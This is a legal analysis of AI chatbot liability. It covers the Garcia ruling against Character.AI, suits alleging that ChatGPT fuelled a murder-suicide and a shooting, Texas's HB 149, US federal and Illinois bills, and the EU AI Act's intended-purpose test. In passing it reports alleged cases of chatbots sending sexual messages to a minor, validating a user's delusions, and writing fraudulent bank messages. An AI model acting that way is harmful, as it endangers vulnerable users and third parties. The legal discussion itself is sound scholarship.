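The most important ruling so far on a chatbot's design came from Florida. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI in April 2023. He became attached to characters modelled on *Game of Thrones*, exchanged romantic and sexual messages with them, and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of her claims. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) takes Garcia's allegations as true for the purpose of that decision.

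The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service, so product liability did not apply. Conway accepted neither side's position in full. Courts generally refuse to treat ideas, words and images as products, but they may treat the thing that delivers them as one. She relied on a Florida case in which a Lyft driver hit a pedestrian, who blamed the app for distracting the driver. The judge in that case called the app a product because the claim concerned its design, not any idea it expressed.

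Conway made the same distinction. Garcia's complaints about what the characters wrote concerned expression. She also complained that the app did not check users' ages, had no way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms such as stuttering, and did not let users exclude indecent content. Conway held that Character.AI is a product to the extent that the claims arise from such defects, reasoning that the harmful conversations were only possible because of the alleged design flaws.

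Her last step is open to criticism, because almost every harmful conversation depends on some feature of the app. If that connection is enough, the distinction between design and content rarely matters. Age checks fit the ruling well, since a court can judge them without reading any messages. Human mannerisms fit less well, because a character's stutter is partly a matter of how the dialogue reads.

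Against the negligence claim, the defendants argued that they had no duty to prevent a suicide, since Florida normally imposes that duty only on someone with custody of the person, such as a hospital. Conway found a duty on broader grounds. Florida law requires anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to take precautions if they can control that risk, and Garcia alleged that the defendants knew the dangers. The app was rated suitable for children 12 and over until August 2024, so the defendants could not easily say that a 14-year-old was an unexpected user.

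Conway also let Garcia proceed with a claim that Google had aided and abetted the sale of a defective product. The start-up's founders had developed an earlier chatbot at Google, which refused to release it on safety grounds, and Google's researchers had warned that people would read too much meaning into such a system's output. Google later supplied the start-up with computing power. Conway distinguished *Taamneh*, where Twitter had offered ISIS the same service it offered everyone else, because Google offered its services only to sophisticated customers and had tailored them to this one. That reading is generous to the plaintiff, since many companies buy tailored cloud computing, but Google's inside knowledge of the technology made its position unusual.

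The case ended without a verdict or an appeal ruling. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google told the court they had agreed to settle on undisclosed terms. Conway's order therefore remains one trial judge's view of a complaint. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, treats the order as confirmation that courts are extending the reasoning of the social media cases to chatbots. The law professor Goldman was more sceptical in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, writing that early wins of this kind might give plaintiffs "false hope" or encourage enough suits to destroy the AI industry. The first prediction seems more likely, given that the defendants here could afford to settle.

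### Suits after violent attacks

When a chatbot user attacks someone else, the victim has not agreed to the chatbot's terms or misused the product. In August 2025, a former technology worker named Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A suit on behalf of his mother's estate is among the coordinated California cases, and a suit on behalf of his own estate is in federal court. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the suits allege that ChatGPT validated his belief that his mother was spying on him and convinced him that he was a "warrior with divine purpose".

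The only reported ruling is procedural. In April 2026 a California federal judge let the suit for Soelberg's estate proceed alongside the state case because he had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve it, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025). The mother's estate has the stronger claim. OpenAI can blame Soelberg in both cases, but in hers a finding that he was mostly at fault would only reduce what OpenAI has to pay, and in California it would not reduce OpenAI's share of economic losses such as funeral costs. His estate is seeking compensation for the consequences of a killing he carried out, so it will have to show that he was too ill to be fully responsible and that the chatbot made him worse.

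A woman has also sued over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn. No ruling has been reported.

OpenAI's position on duty is orthodox. People generally have no duty to prevent a stranger's crimes. The best-known exception comes from a 1976 California decision, which held that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. A chatbot developer has no patients and may have nobody reading the conversation. If the shooting suit depended on a failure to warn the police, the plaintiffs would probably have to prove that OpenAI knew about this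 particular user.

The plaintiff can avoid part of that difficulty by challenging the product itself. Conway's reasoning in *Garcia* would help her because it depends on whether releasing the chatbot created a general risk that the company could control, not on whether the company knew of a particular plan. The judge in the shooting case doesn't have to follow that reasoning, and the facts differ. Garcia's son was a user whom the app allegedly harmed directly, while the shooter chose to harm others. The more people's decisions come between the design and the injury, the harder it is to call the design the cause.

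In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI in San Francisco because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the judge kept his account blocked and ordered OpenAI to hand over his chat logs. OpenAI said it had suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. She sued the next day. Edelson, who also represents her, says OpenAI had refused to act for months. The dates will matter because, after a specific complaint, a company can no longer say it could not have foreseen what that user might do.

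Like Suzanne Adams, the retired teacher agreed to nothing, but her design claim is weaker than the families' claims in one respect. Product liability covers injuries to people and damage to property, and courts generally exclude purely financial losses, so a fraud victim who lost only her savings probably could not recover under it. Negligence law has a similar limit, with exceptions. She could therefore lose even with excellent proof that a fraud filter was cheap, while a bereaved family with weaker proof of a safer design could reach a jury.

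### Speech, services and Section 230

The argument that software is not a product has some old support. In 1991 a federal appeals court in California rejected a product liability claim by two people who became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, holding that the book's ideas were not a product. But the court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them like instruments, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might also count as a product. A chatbot partly resembles each, because it explains things, as the encyclopedia did, and also performs tasks for a particular user.

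Courts disagree about whether social media platforms are products, as Conway noted. A California state judge considered Facebook more like a service, while a federal judge in the same state let product claims proceed over particular functions of several platforms. The second approach is more sensible for a chatbot because it lets a court examine age checks, moderation flags and memory without treating every sentence the model generates as a defective product.

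The First Amendment argument is more serious. Courts have rejected suits that blamed *Dungeons & Dragons* for a suicide, and others that blamed violent films and video games for killings, partly because holding makers liable for ideas would restrict everyone's access to them. Conway agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the defendants had relied on analogies without explaining why words strung together by a language model express anything.

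She drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Barrett, who had suggested that an algorithm carrying out a company's own choice to exclude a message is probably expressive, while an AI system left to make that choice itself might not be. This distinction creates a problem for both sides in *Raine*. The more strongly the family proves that the Model Spec determined what ChatGPT wrote to Adam, the more the replies look like OpenAI's own expressive choices. If OpenAI instead shows that the replies broke its rules, it weakens its claim to them as its speech and makes them look more like a malfunction.

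OpenAI has also pleaded Section 230. That defence is hard to reconcile with a claim that the replies are OpenAI's own speech, although a defendant may plead alternative defences. No court is reported to have decided whether Section 230 covers text that a chatbot generates. Conway's order does not list Section 230 among the defences in *Garcia*.

Even if a judge decided that ChatGPT's replies count as the user's content, the family's claim might survive. In 2021 the same federal appeals court let parents sue Snap, the maker of Snapchat, over a filter that showed users' speed. Their sons had died in a car going more than 100 miles an hour, and the parents alleged that the filter encouraged such speeds. The court held that Section 230 did not apply because the parents were suing over the app's design, not anything a user had published. The Raines' claims about ignored flags and missing age checks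 fit that decision closely, though their claim that the chatbot should have written something different fits it less well.

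## Texas's intent-based AI law and bills that reward documentation

Families who blame a chatbot for a death can sue over its design without proving what the developer intended. By contrast, most prohibitions in Texas's general AI statute apply only to a company that intended the harm, and the attorney general can begin an inquiry by asking what the system is for. Two bills, one in Congress and one in Illinois, would go further by shielding developers that publish certain documents.

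### What the Texas act prohibits

Governor Greg Abbott signed the act, also known as HB 149, in June 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counted Texas as the fourth American state with an AI law that covers every industry. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* applies to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system in Texas, or whose product Texans use. The prohibitions that matter most to a private developer differ in how they describe intent:

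- developing or deploying a system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" self-harm, harm to others or crime;
- developing or deploying a system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a protected class, such as a race, sex or religion;
- developing or deploying a system with the "sole intent" of impairing someone's constitutional rights;
- developing or distributing a system with the "sole intent" of producing, or helping to produce, child sexual abuse images or illegal deepfakes;
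- "intentionally" developing or distributing a chatbot that describes sexual conduct while imitating a child.

Two of these prohibitions apply only to a developer's "sole" intent, so they exclude almost all general-purpose models, whose developers need only one other real purpose. That is more generous to developers than the staple-article rule, under which Sony's recorder needed substantial lawful uses. Grok would fall outside both prohibitions, since xAI also meant it to answer questions and write software. Even the maker of an "undressing" app could add a feature for trying on swimwear and argue that it had two aims, though a judge might dismiss the second as a sham. The prohibitions on encouraging crime and on discrimination don't contain the word "sole", so a bad aim counts there even if the company also had good ones.

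The act also limits how the state can prove discrimination. Suppose an employer's software invites 30 of every 100 male applicants to interview but only 15 of every 100 women. Under federal employment law, such a gap, called a disparate impact, can make an employer liable unless the employer justifies the screening method. Under the Texas act, a disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself" to show intent. The attorney general could still use it as evidence alongside an email asking for software that favours men, or proof that the seller found the cause and kept it because clients liked the results.

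State Representative Giovanni Capriglione, who sponsored the act, had earlier introduced a bill with the same title that focused on results. It would have defined algorithmic discrimination as any condition in which a deployed system "creates" unlawful discrimination.

### The developer's description as the first exhibit

Only the attorney general can bring a case under the act, and the office must run a web page where consumers can complain. After receiving a complaint there, the attorney general may send the company a civil investigative demand, an order to hand over information before any lawsuit. The first item the attorney general may request is a "high-level description" of the system's purpose, intended use, benefits and the setting in which it operates. The attorney general may also request information about training data, inputs and outputs, performance measures, known limitations,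 monitoring and safeguards, and any other document reasonably necessary for the inquiry.

Because most violations depend on intent, both sides are likely to cite the company's description first. The company writes it after learning of the complaint, probably with its lawyers' help, so it is weaker evidence of the company's purpose than anything written earlier. The state will mainly compare it with other evidence. If the company describes a tool for business letters but its advertisements promise something else, the company has to explain the difference, and it can't easily change its account later.

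A careful developer has little to fear from the request. A "high-level" answer needs no more detail than most model cards contain, and a list of uses as broad as the one Google publishes for Gemini would probably be enough. Under the two "sole intent" prohibitions, a truthful list of ordinary uses could almost end the inquiry. The later items in the request are riskier for the company, because known limitations and monitoring records can show what its staff had noticed.

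### Cure, penalties and defences

The attorney general must notify a company in writing of an alleged violation and then wait 60 days before suing. The state can't sue if, in that time, the company cures the violation, states in writing and documents that it has done so, and changes its internal policies where necessary to prevent a repeat.

A company that doesn't cure a curable violation owes $10,000 to $12,000 for each one. The same range applies if it breaks the promises in its written statement. A violation the court considers uncurable costs $80,000 to $200,000. A continuing violation costs $2,000 to $40,000 a day, or up to $1.2 million over 30 days. The court can also order the company to stop, and a state agency can suspend or revoke a licence it issued to the violator.

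The act includes an unusual defence under which a defendant is not liable if it "discovers a violation" through testing, including red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave), through outside feedback, or by following a state agency's guidelines. The defence also covers violations found through an internal review, if the company substantially complies with a recognised risk framework such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

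This defence fits the rest of the act badly, because a company rarely needs testers to discover its own intentions. The act also presumes that a defendant used "reasonable care", although none of the main prohibitions depends on care. Both provisions would make more sense in a negligence law, and they may be left over from an earlier draft. Read literally, the testing defence doesn't require the company to fix what it found, although a court would probably hesitate to excuse a company that knowingly left a fault unfixed.

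The other main defence applies when "another person" uses the defendant's system in a manner the act prohibits. For example, it protects a model developer whose customer builds a chatbot that urges people to harm themselves. It doesn't distinguish between a developer that knew nothing of the customer's plans and one that shared the customer's intent, so a court would have to decide whether lawmakers meant to protect the latter.

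### The bank messages in Texas

Suppose the retired teacher lives in Texas and reports the fraudulent bank messages on the attorney general's web page. The act applies because the developer's chatbot is available in the state. The closest prohibition is on encouraging "criminal activity", and it doesn't mention helping. The man had already decided to commit fraud when he asked the chatbot to write the messages. The chatbot helped him, but it is hard to call that incitement, let alone incitement the developer intended.

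The attorney general could still send a demand. The developer would describe a product for coding and office work and enclose its ban on fraud and impersonation. The state could also ask for known limitations, and so obtain the testers' report that the model would write a convincing fake bank message for anyone. That report would show that the developer knew about the problem, but not that it aimed to encourage fraud, and the developer might cite it under the testing defence. The inquiry would probably end there.

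The result could change if the developer had published the advertisement imagined earlier, "Write to them as their bank, and they'll pay without checking." That sentence encourages a crime and leaves little doubt about the aim. The attorney general would send a notice, and the developer would presumably delete the advertisement, add a fraud filter, rewrite its marketing rules and submit its statement within 60 days. If those steps cured the violation, the state could not sue. The state could argue that a fraud that has already emptied a woman's savings account is uncurable and so falls in the higher range of penalties. The act doesn't define "uncurable", so a court would have to settle the point.

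The misuse defence would probably not protect the developer. The man's fraud is a crime under other laws, but he didn't develop or deploy a system that encourages crime, so he didn't use the chatbot in a way this act prohibits. The case against the developer would also be based on its own advertisement.

Any penalty would go to the state. The act doesn't let private individuals sue over a violation, so the teacher would still need her own claim for negligence or for aiding the fraud.

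### Enforcement so far

No public case under the act is known from its first eleven months. The attorney general may still have used it without the public knowing, because the act doesn't require the office to publish its notices, and a company that cures a violation in time never appears in court.

The Grok scandal, which began as the act took effect, was the first obvious opportunity to enforce it. Hoodline (2026) reported that Texas Democrats pressed the attorney general, Ken Paxton, to act. State representative Mihaela Plesa, one of them, thought he had "the authority to ask X to shut down" while the state investigated. Under the act, however, he could not have forced X to shut down without giving notice and waiting 60 days, and the words "sole intent" would then have given xAI a strong defence. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) reported that by late October Texas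 had taken no action against Musk over Grok. It also noted that Musk was funding Paxton's campaign for the US Senate, so the act's wording may not fully explain the inaction.

Paxton sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 23 October. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026) describes two counts, one under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and the other under a law on children's online safety. Neither relies on HB 149, although the petition alleges that ChatGPT "promotes self-harm to users while falsely representing its safety", and the first half of that phrase describes almost exactly what HB 149 prohibits. The allegation of false representation probably explains the choice of law. HB 149 would require Texas to prove that OpenAI aimed to encourage self-harm, whereas under the Deceptive Trade Practices Act the state can compare OpenAI's safety claims with what the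 product did and seek up to $10,000 per violation. Texas also wants the court to bar minors from ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI releasing new models in the state without an independent evaluator's approval. Kite (2026), in *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*, also describes the case as one about deceptive safety marketing. No court has ruled on it.

Texas has used the deception law this way against many technology companies. Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026) lists suits against Netflix, Meta and WhatsApp in one month. In *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (2026), Bracewell and Syed warn that, under the state's interpretation, an "old, obscure or subjective" statement can violate the law even if no consumer relied on it. A model card is therefore riskier for a developer under the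 deception law than under the AI law.

Enforcement may change in 2027. Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas* reports that voters have elected a new attorney general and a new governor who both promised more regulation of industry. The law's wording on intent will stay the same unless the legislature changes it.

### Immunity in return for a model card

Good documentation helps a company defend itself in Texas, and it would give a company immunity under a federal bill, the *RISE Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced in June 2025. The bill covers errors that an AI product makes when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a model card and a "model specification" before release, keep both up to date, and tell professionals about the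 product's known limitations, the ways it fails and the fields it suits.

The bill's definition of the specification includes the system prompt, any other text that the model receives and the user can't see, the guiding documents that developers use in training, and the instructions they give to people who rate the model's answers. A developer could withhold only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each deletion in writing. Companies publish far less than this now. Anthropic, for instance, publishes only part of its system prompts.

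The standard for the model card is looser. The card must be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers", so a vague description of intended uses is enough if every large developer's description is vague.

The immunity would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct, and injured people could still bring state claims for fraud or knowing misrepresentation. Developers would have 30 days to update their documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new fault. A developer that missed the deadline would lose its immunity only for harm that the missing update caused.

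Senator Cynthia Lummis denies that this is "blanket immunity" in her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025). She argues that professionals have a duty to check their tools, and that they need to know how a tool works before they can check it. This argument is most persuasive when the professional could have caught the mistake, and weaker when a radiologist relies on software because it finds things that she can't see. Her patient never reads the model card, and if the developer had merely been careless, the patient could sue only the radiologist. The bill would not affect the teacher's case, because a fraudster is not a learned professional serving a client.

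PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* showed the bill still in the Senate Commerce Committee in mid-2026, after its intended effective date.

### Illinois and catastrophic harm

Illinois Senate Bill 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, concerns much larger disasters. It defines a "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model causes or "materially" enables. The harm must come either from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or from criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million of computing.

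A developer that had published two documents would be liable for a critical harm only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The first document is a safety and security protocol, which summarises how the developer tests for such harms, what results would concern it and how it might respond. The second is a transparency report on the tests it ran for the model. The developer must have followed its protocol before release, but the bill sets no minimum for the protocol's quality and doesn't require the model to pass any test. A developer could skip both documents if it did not expect the model to differ materially in capability or risk from one it had already evaluated.

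Under the bill, a developer whose ordinary negligence helped someone defraud one retired teacher could still be liable to her, but a developer whose ordinary negligence helped someone kill 100 people with a chemical weapon could not be liable to their families. Legislators sometimes limit liability for disasters because a single claim could bankrupt a company and leave most victims unpaid. They can pair the limit with compulsory insurance or a compensation fund, but this bill includes neither.

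OpenAI supported the bill, according to PPC Land, which described the support as a notable shift for a company that had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills. Critics called the bill unusually permissive. The best argument for it is that it gives developers a strong reason to write down their safety procedures and follow them, and developers could still be sued for recklessness. A developer that released a model after its own tests revealed a serious danger might well be reckless.

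The bill missed its committee deadlines, and on 22 May 2026 the state senate sent it back to the committee that assigns bills (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). The legislature passed a different bill, SB 315, which would require yearly outside audits of the largest developers from 2028, once the governor signed it (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*). SB 315 gives private individuals no right to sue, but it also doesn't offer developers immunity in return for documentation. In July, the Daily Herald quoted one of its backers as saying the alternative was to let "a handful of actors" escape accountability and leave ordinary people with the costs.

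### The White House on third parties' misuse

In March 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress for a national standard that would override many state AI laws. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes that states should not be able to "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". That sentence makes no exception for a developer that intended or encouraged the conduct, and it does not make protection depend on documentation. Taken alone, it would protect developers more than the Texas act, the RISE Act or the Illinois bill.

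Other parts of the framework limit it by letting states enforce general laws against AI developers, including laws to protect children, prevent fraud and protect consumers. Minnesota's fines over nude deepfakes look like what the administration wants to stop. Virginia's suit over Grok would have a better chance, because it uses a general consumer law and accuses the companies themselves of making false statements. If Congress adopted the framework as written, states would have even more reason to build their cases on what developers had said about their products.

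The word "penalize" would also cause disputes. A fine is a penalty, but damages usually compensate the injured person, so the teacher might still be able to sue for negligence. The developer could reply that the framework warns Congress against "open-ended liability", though that warning appears in the part on children.

The administration argues that companies can't build a national industry under "fifty discordant" standards. *White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies, Not People* (2026), from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, quotes the group's director, Alan Butler, as saying that the plan would promote corporate interests over the public's. Republicans don't all agree on liability. Alston & Bird noted that Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill, published two days before the framework, differed from it on AI developers' liability and would also have repealed Section 230.

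The recommendations are nonbinding, as Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026) explain in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, so they change nothing until Congress legislates. When Abbott signed HB 149, he told state agencies to protect Texas's federal funding if Congress ever barred states from enforcing AI rules. His statement is attached to the Texas Legislature's signed copy of the bill.

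### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed nearly the reverse in September 2025. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would treat AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government sue in federal court. A developer could be liable for careless design, for inadequate warnings, for breaking an express promise about the product, or for selling a system that was unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". Liability on the last ground would be strict, applying even to a developer that had taken all possible care.

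For a design claim, the bill generally adopts the Restatement's requirement of a reasonable alternative design, with an exception for designs that are "manifestly unreasonable". Its definition of harm is broader than usual in product liability because it includes financial injury. The teacher could therefore sue over her savings, even without a contract with the developer. She would still have to prove that a fraud filter or some other change would have reduced the risk, and that the chatbot was not reasonably safe without it. The developer would answer that banks ask for the same letters as fraudsters do.

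Under this bill, a developer's published texts could create liability as well as prove it, because any "material, positive statement" about the product counts as an express warranty. If a model card said that the model refuses to impersonate banks, and the model did not refuse the man, the teacher could sue over the broken promise without proving carelessness. A general boast that the model can write messages in any voice would not help her, because the model did that.

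The stated intended use matters most for dividing liability between companies. A deployer, which in this bill includes anyone who uses a system or offers it to others, takes on a developer's liability if it causes the harm by deliberately misusing the product "contrary to its intended use." If no intended use is specified, a court would infer one from the market the developer targeted and how it distributed the product. Developers would have a reason to state intended uses narrowly, so that more of their customers' mistakes counted as misuse, but a narrow statement would not remove their own liability for foreseeable misuse. The bill would also ban terms that choose the court or unreasonably limit liability for such harm, including clauses like the one xAI relied on to move cases to Texas.

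Durbin argued that letting victims sue would "force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind", according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. The Senate Judiciary Committee published support from the Social Media Victims Law Center and from the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers and so has an interest in more suits. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg objected that the bill would cover harm that happened before it became law if the victim sued afterwards, which raises questions of fairness and due process. A developer could fairly add that the cost of strict liability for misuse is hard to estimate when a product has so many possible uses.

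The bill went to the Judiciary Committee on the day its sponsors introduced it, and BillTrack50 listed no later action by mid-2026. Senators Peter Welch and Angus King joined as cosponsors in March, but PolicyRisk's *S2937* showed no votes on the bill.

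## The EU AI Act's test of intended purpose

The AI LEAD Act would give developers a reason to state their intended uses narrowly. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, gives them a stronger one, because how a developer describes its system can determine whether the Act's heaviest duties apply.

The idea comes from EU product law, under which a manufacturer states what its product is for and must then meet the rules for products of that kind. In 2012 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, took this approach in a dispute involving BioSemi, a Dutch company that sold equipment for recording brain activity. A competitor argued that the equipment needed certification as a medical device. The Court held that it was a medical device only if BioSemi intended it for a medical purpose. It was not enough that a hospital could have used it to record a patient's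 brain activity.

This approach lets regulators classify a product before anyone has used it. A company has to classify its AI system before releasing it in the EU, whereas American judges have mostly examined a company's words after something went wrong.

### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

In the AI Act, the "provider" is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, and a "deployer" is an organisation that uses the system in its work. Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use". The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, lists the evidence of that purpose as the provider's instructions for use, its promotional or sales materials and statements, and its technical documentation. The definition does not mention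 the system's design or the provider's knowledge of its customers, both of which the FDA may use as evidence of intent.

Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the system's intended purpose but that predictable human behaviour, or contact with other systems, may bring about (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 3*).

A system's intended purpose determines whether it is "high-risk" and so subject to most of the Act's requirements. Foreseeable misuse matters mainly once a system is classed as high-risk, because its provider must then identify and reduce the risks of such misuse. Under the Act's recitals, introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret it, providers should plan for readily predictable behaviour but need not retrain the system to cope with it.

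A company that sells exam-marking software must plan for a lecturer who accepts every mark without checking it. The provider of a general chatbot has no such duty if marking exams is outside the chatbot's intended purpose, even if the same lecturer uses it just as carelessly.

### From purpose to risk class

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment on 19 May, treat the list as exhaustive and equate "intended to be used", the phrase in most of its entries, with the provider's intended purpose. If that purpose includes none of the listed uses, the system cannot be high-risk under Annex III.

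The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, train it on suitable data, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and check before release that the system complies with the Act. The fine for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Adding a human reviewer does not change a system's class, because it does not change what the system is for. *Employment Spotlight*, a note on the draft by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, warns employers not to assume otherwise. Anthropic's requirement of expert review for certain recommendations would therefore be a useful safeguard but would not take a system out of its class.

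In *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper explains that a provider may claim an exemption from high-risk classification for a system with a listed purpose if the system does one of four limited jobs, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for a person's own assessment. The provider must record its reasoning and register the system. Systems that profile people, meaning they automatically evaluate personal characteristics, cannot be exempted.

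A provider also cannot avoid the category by splitting one tool into several harmless-looking modules. If the modules together influence a decision in a listed use, the European Commission would treat them as one system. In the American suit against NVIDIA, the plaintiffs benefited from separating a script from the toolkit around it, but a European regulator will more often want to combine the parts.

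AI outside Annex III can also be high-risk if it serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The provider's description of the system matters less in these cases. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, defines a safety component partly by its intended purpose of preventing or reducing danger. But however its provider describes it, a component also qualifies if its failure would endanger people or property.

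### A chatbot that could do any of it

A general chatbot can mark exams, assess loan applications and rank job applicants, even if its provider has never mentioned these tasks. If only named purposes counted, a small company that sold a hiring tool would have to meet the requirements, while a large company whose chatbot did the same job for more people would not.

In paragraph 12 of the draft, the European Commission tries to close this gap. It considers a system's documents together, including its terms of service, usage policy and sales materials. If they present the system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

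A provider may exclude high-risk uses in its terms, but the exclusion fails if the provider's examples or general presentation promote those uses. The limits must be clear, concrete and the same in every document. DLA Piper reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. It thinks the presumption may be hard to rebut, because many providers openly promote their products for recruitment, legal research or public administration.

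If a provider in Europe described a chatbot with a vague list of uses, like Google's for Gemini, and no exclusions, it would invite the Commission to conclude that hiring and credit scoring are among the chatbot's purposes. Vague descriptions have the opposite effect in American courts.

The Commission's position on silence is open to challenge. Article 3(12) refers to a use that the provider has specified, and a provider that calls its chatbot good for everything has not obviously specified the ranking of job applicants. The Commission also uses what is foreseeable to decide what is intended, although the Act puts foreseeable misuse outside the intended purpose. The Commission's best answer is that "everything" includes hiring, so a provider that sells a product for all office work can't object when a regulator treats hiring as an intended use. The guidelines are not binding, and only the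 Court of Justice can settle the point. The Commission took comments until 23 July, and no final version is known to have been published.

### Ranking applicants for a hotel job

Suppose a hotel group asks a general chatbot to read 300 applications for reception work and rank the applicants. Annex III lists recruitment. DLA Piper expects tools that score or rank candidates to be high-risk in most cases, but tools that only remove duplicates or schedule interviews may not be. Ranking people by suitability is almost certainly profiling, so the exemption for modest tasks would not apply.

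In the simplest version, the developer advertises help with "any task at work" and doesn't mention hiring in its usage policy. Under the draft, the chatbot is high-risk and the developer must meet the requirements. The hotel group is a deployer with lighter duties, such as following the instructions, assigning someone to oversee the system and telling applicants about it.

If the usage policy forbids customers from selecting, ranking or assessing job applicants, and the help pages, sales presentations and model card all repeat the ban, hiring is outside the intended purpose. The developer would need equally clear exclusions for the other uses in Annex III, since leaving even one open would still make the chatbot high-risk.

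The hotel group may become the provider itself by ranking applicants anyway. Article 25(1)(c) (Springlex, *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*) applies to anyone who modifies the intended purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk. The group would then have to assess and document a system it did not build and cannot inspect.

It is uncertain whether typing a request counts as modifying a system's intended purpose. DLA Piper thinks the user's choice of task can be enough. A court might instead require something more lasting, such as a company-wide hiring assistant with its own system prompt. The think tank CERRE observes in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) that the intended purpose of general-purpose systems can be harder to discern. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

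Under the 2026 amendment, the original provider must normally give a new provider technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. The European Union also added fines for refusing. But this duty does not apply if the original provider has "clearly specified" that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. So the clause that moves the duties to the hotel group also excuses the developer from helping to meet them. That is harsh on the group, although it broke its contract and a careful employer would buy software made for hiring. The applicants are worse off, because their protection now depends on a company that probably cannot provide it.

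In the last version, the policy still forbids ranking applicants, but the developer's website shows a recruiter uploading CVs above the words "Your shortlist in seconds". The clause doesn't protect the developer under the draft, and probably wouldn't without it, because Article 3(12) counts promotional material toward intended purpose. The developer is the provider of a high-risk system, and the hotel group is only a deployer despite breaking the developer's terms. In *Hikma*, small print on a website helped the company because its other statements were vague, whereas this developer's website shows the forbidden use.

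Most real marketing will fall between these versions. An advertisement might offer help to "sales, finance and HR", but some HR tasks, such as writing job descriptions and answering questions about holidays, are not high-risk uses. A developer that wants to keep HR customers would have to say which tasks it means.

Paragraph 12 does not require the chatbot to refuse to rank applicants. A developer whose documents consistently exclude that use could apparently let the chatbot do it for anyone who asked, although a regulator might doubt the exclusion if the developer knew thousands of customers were ignoring it. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, has usually been the regulator for a chatbot whose provider also developed the underlying model. The amendment lets the AI Office inspect premises, examine records and ask staff to explain documents, none of which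 an American plaintiff facing a motion to dismiss can do.

### Uses that the Act bans

An exclusion clause helps a provider even less with practices the Act bans outright. In its February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the Commission expects providers, including those of general-purpose systems, to forbid banned uses in their terms and to build in feasible and proportionate safeguards against reasonably foreseeable misuse. It also says they should not release a system that is reasonably likely to behave, or be directly used, in a prohibited way.

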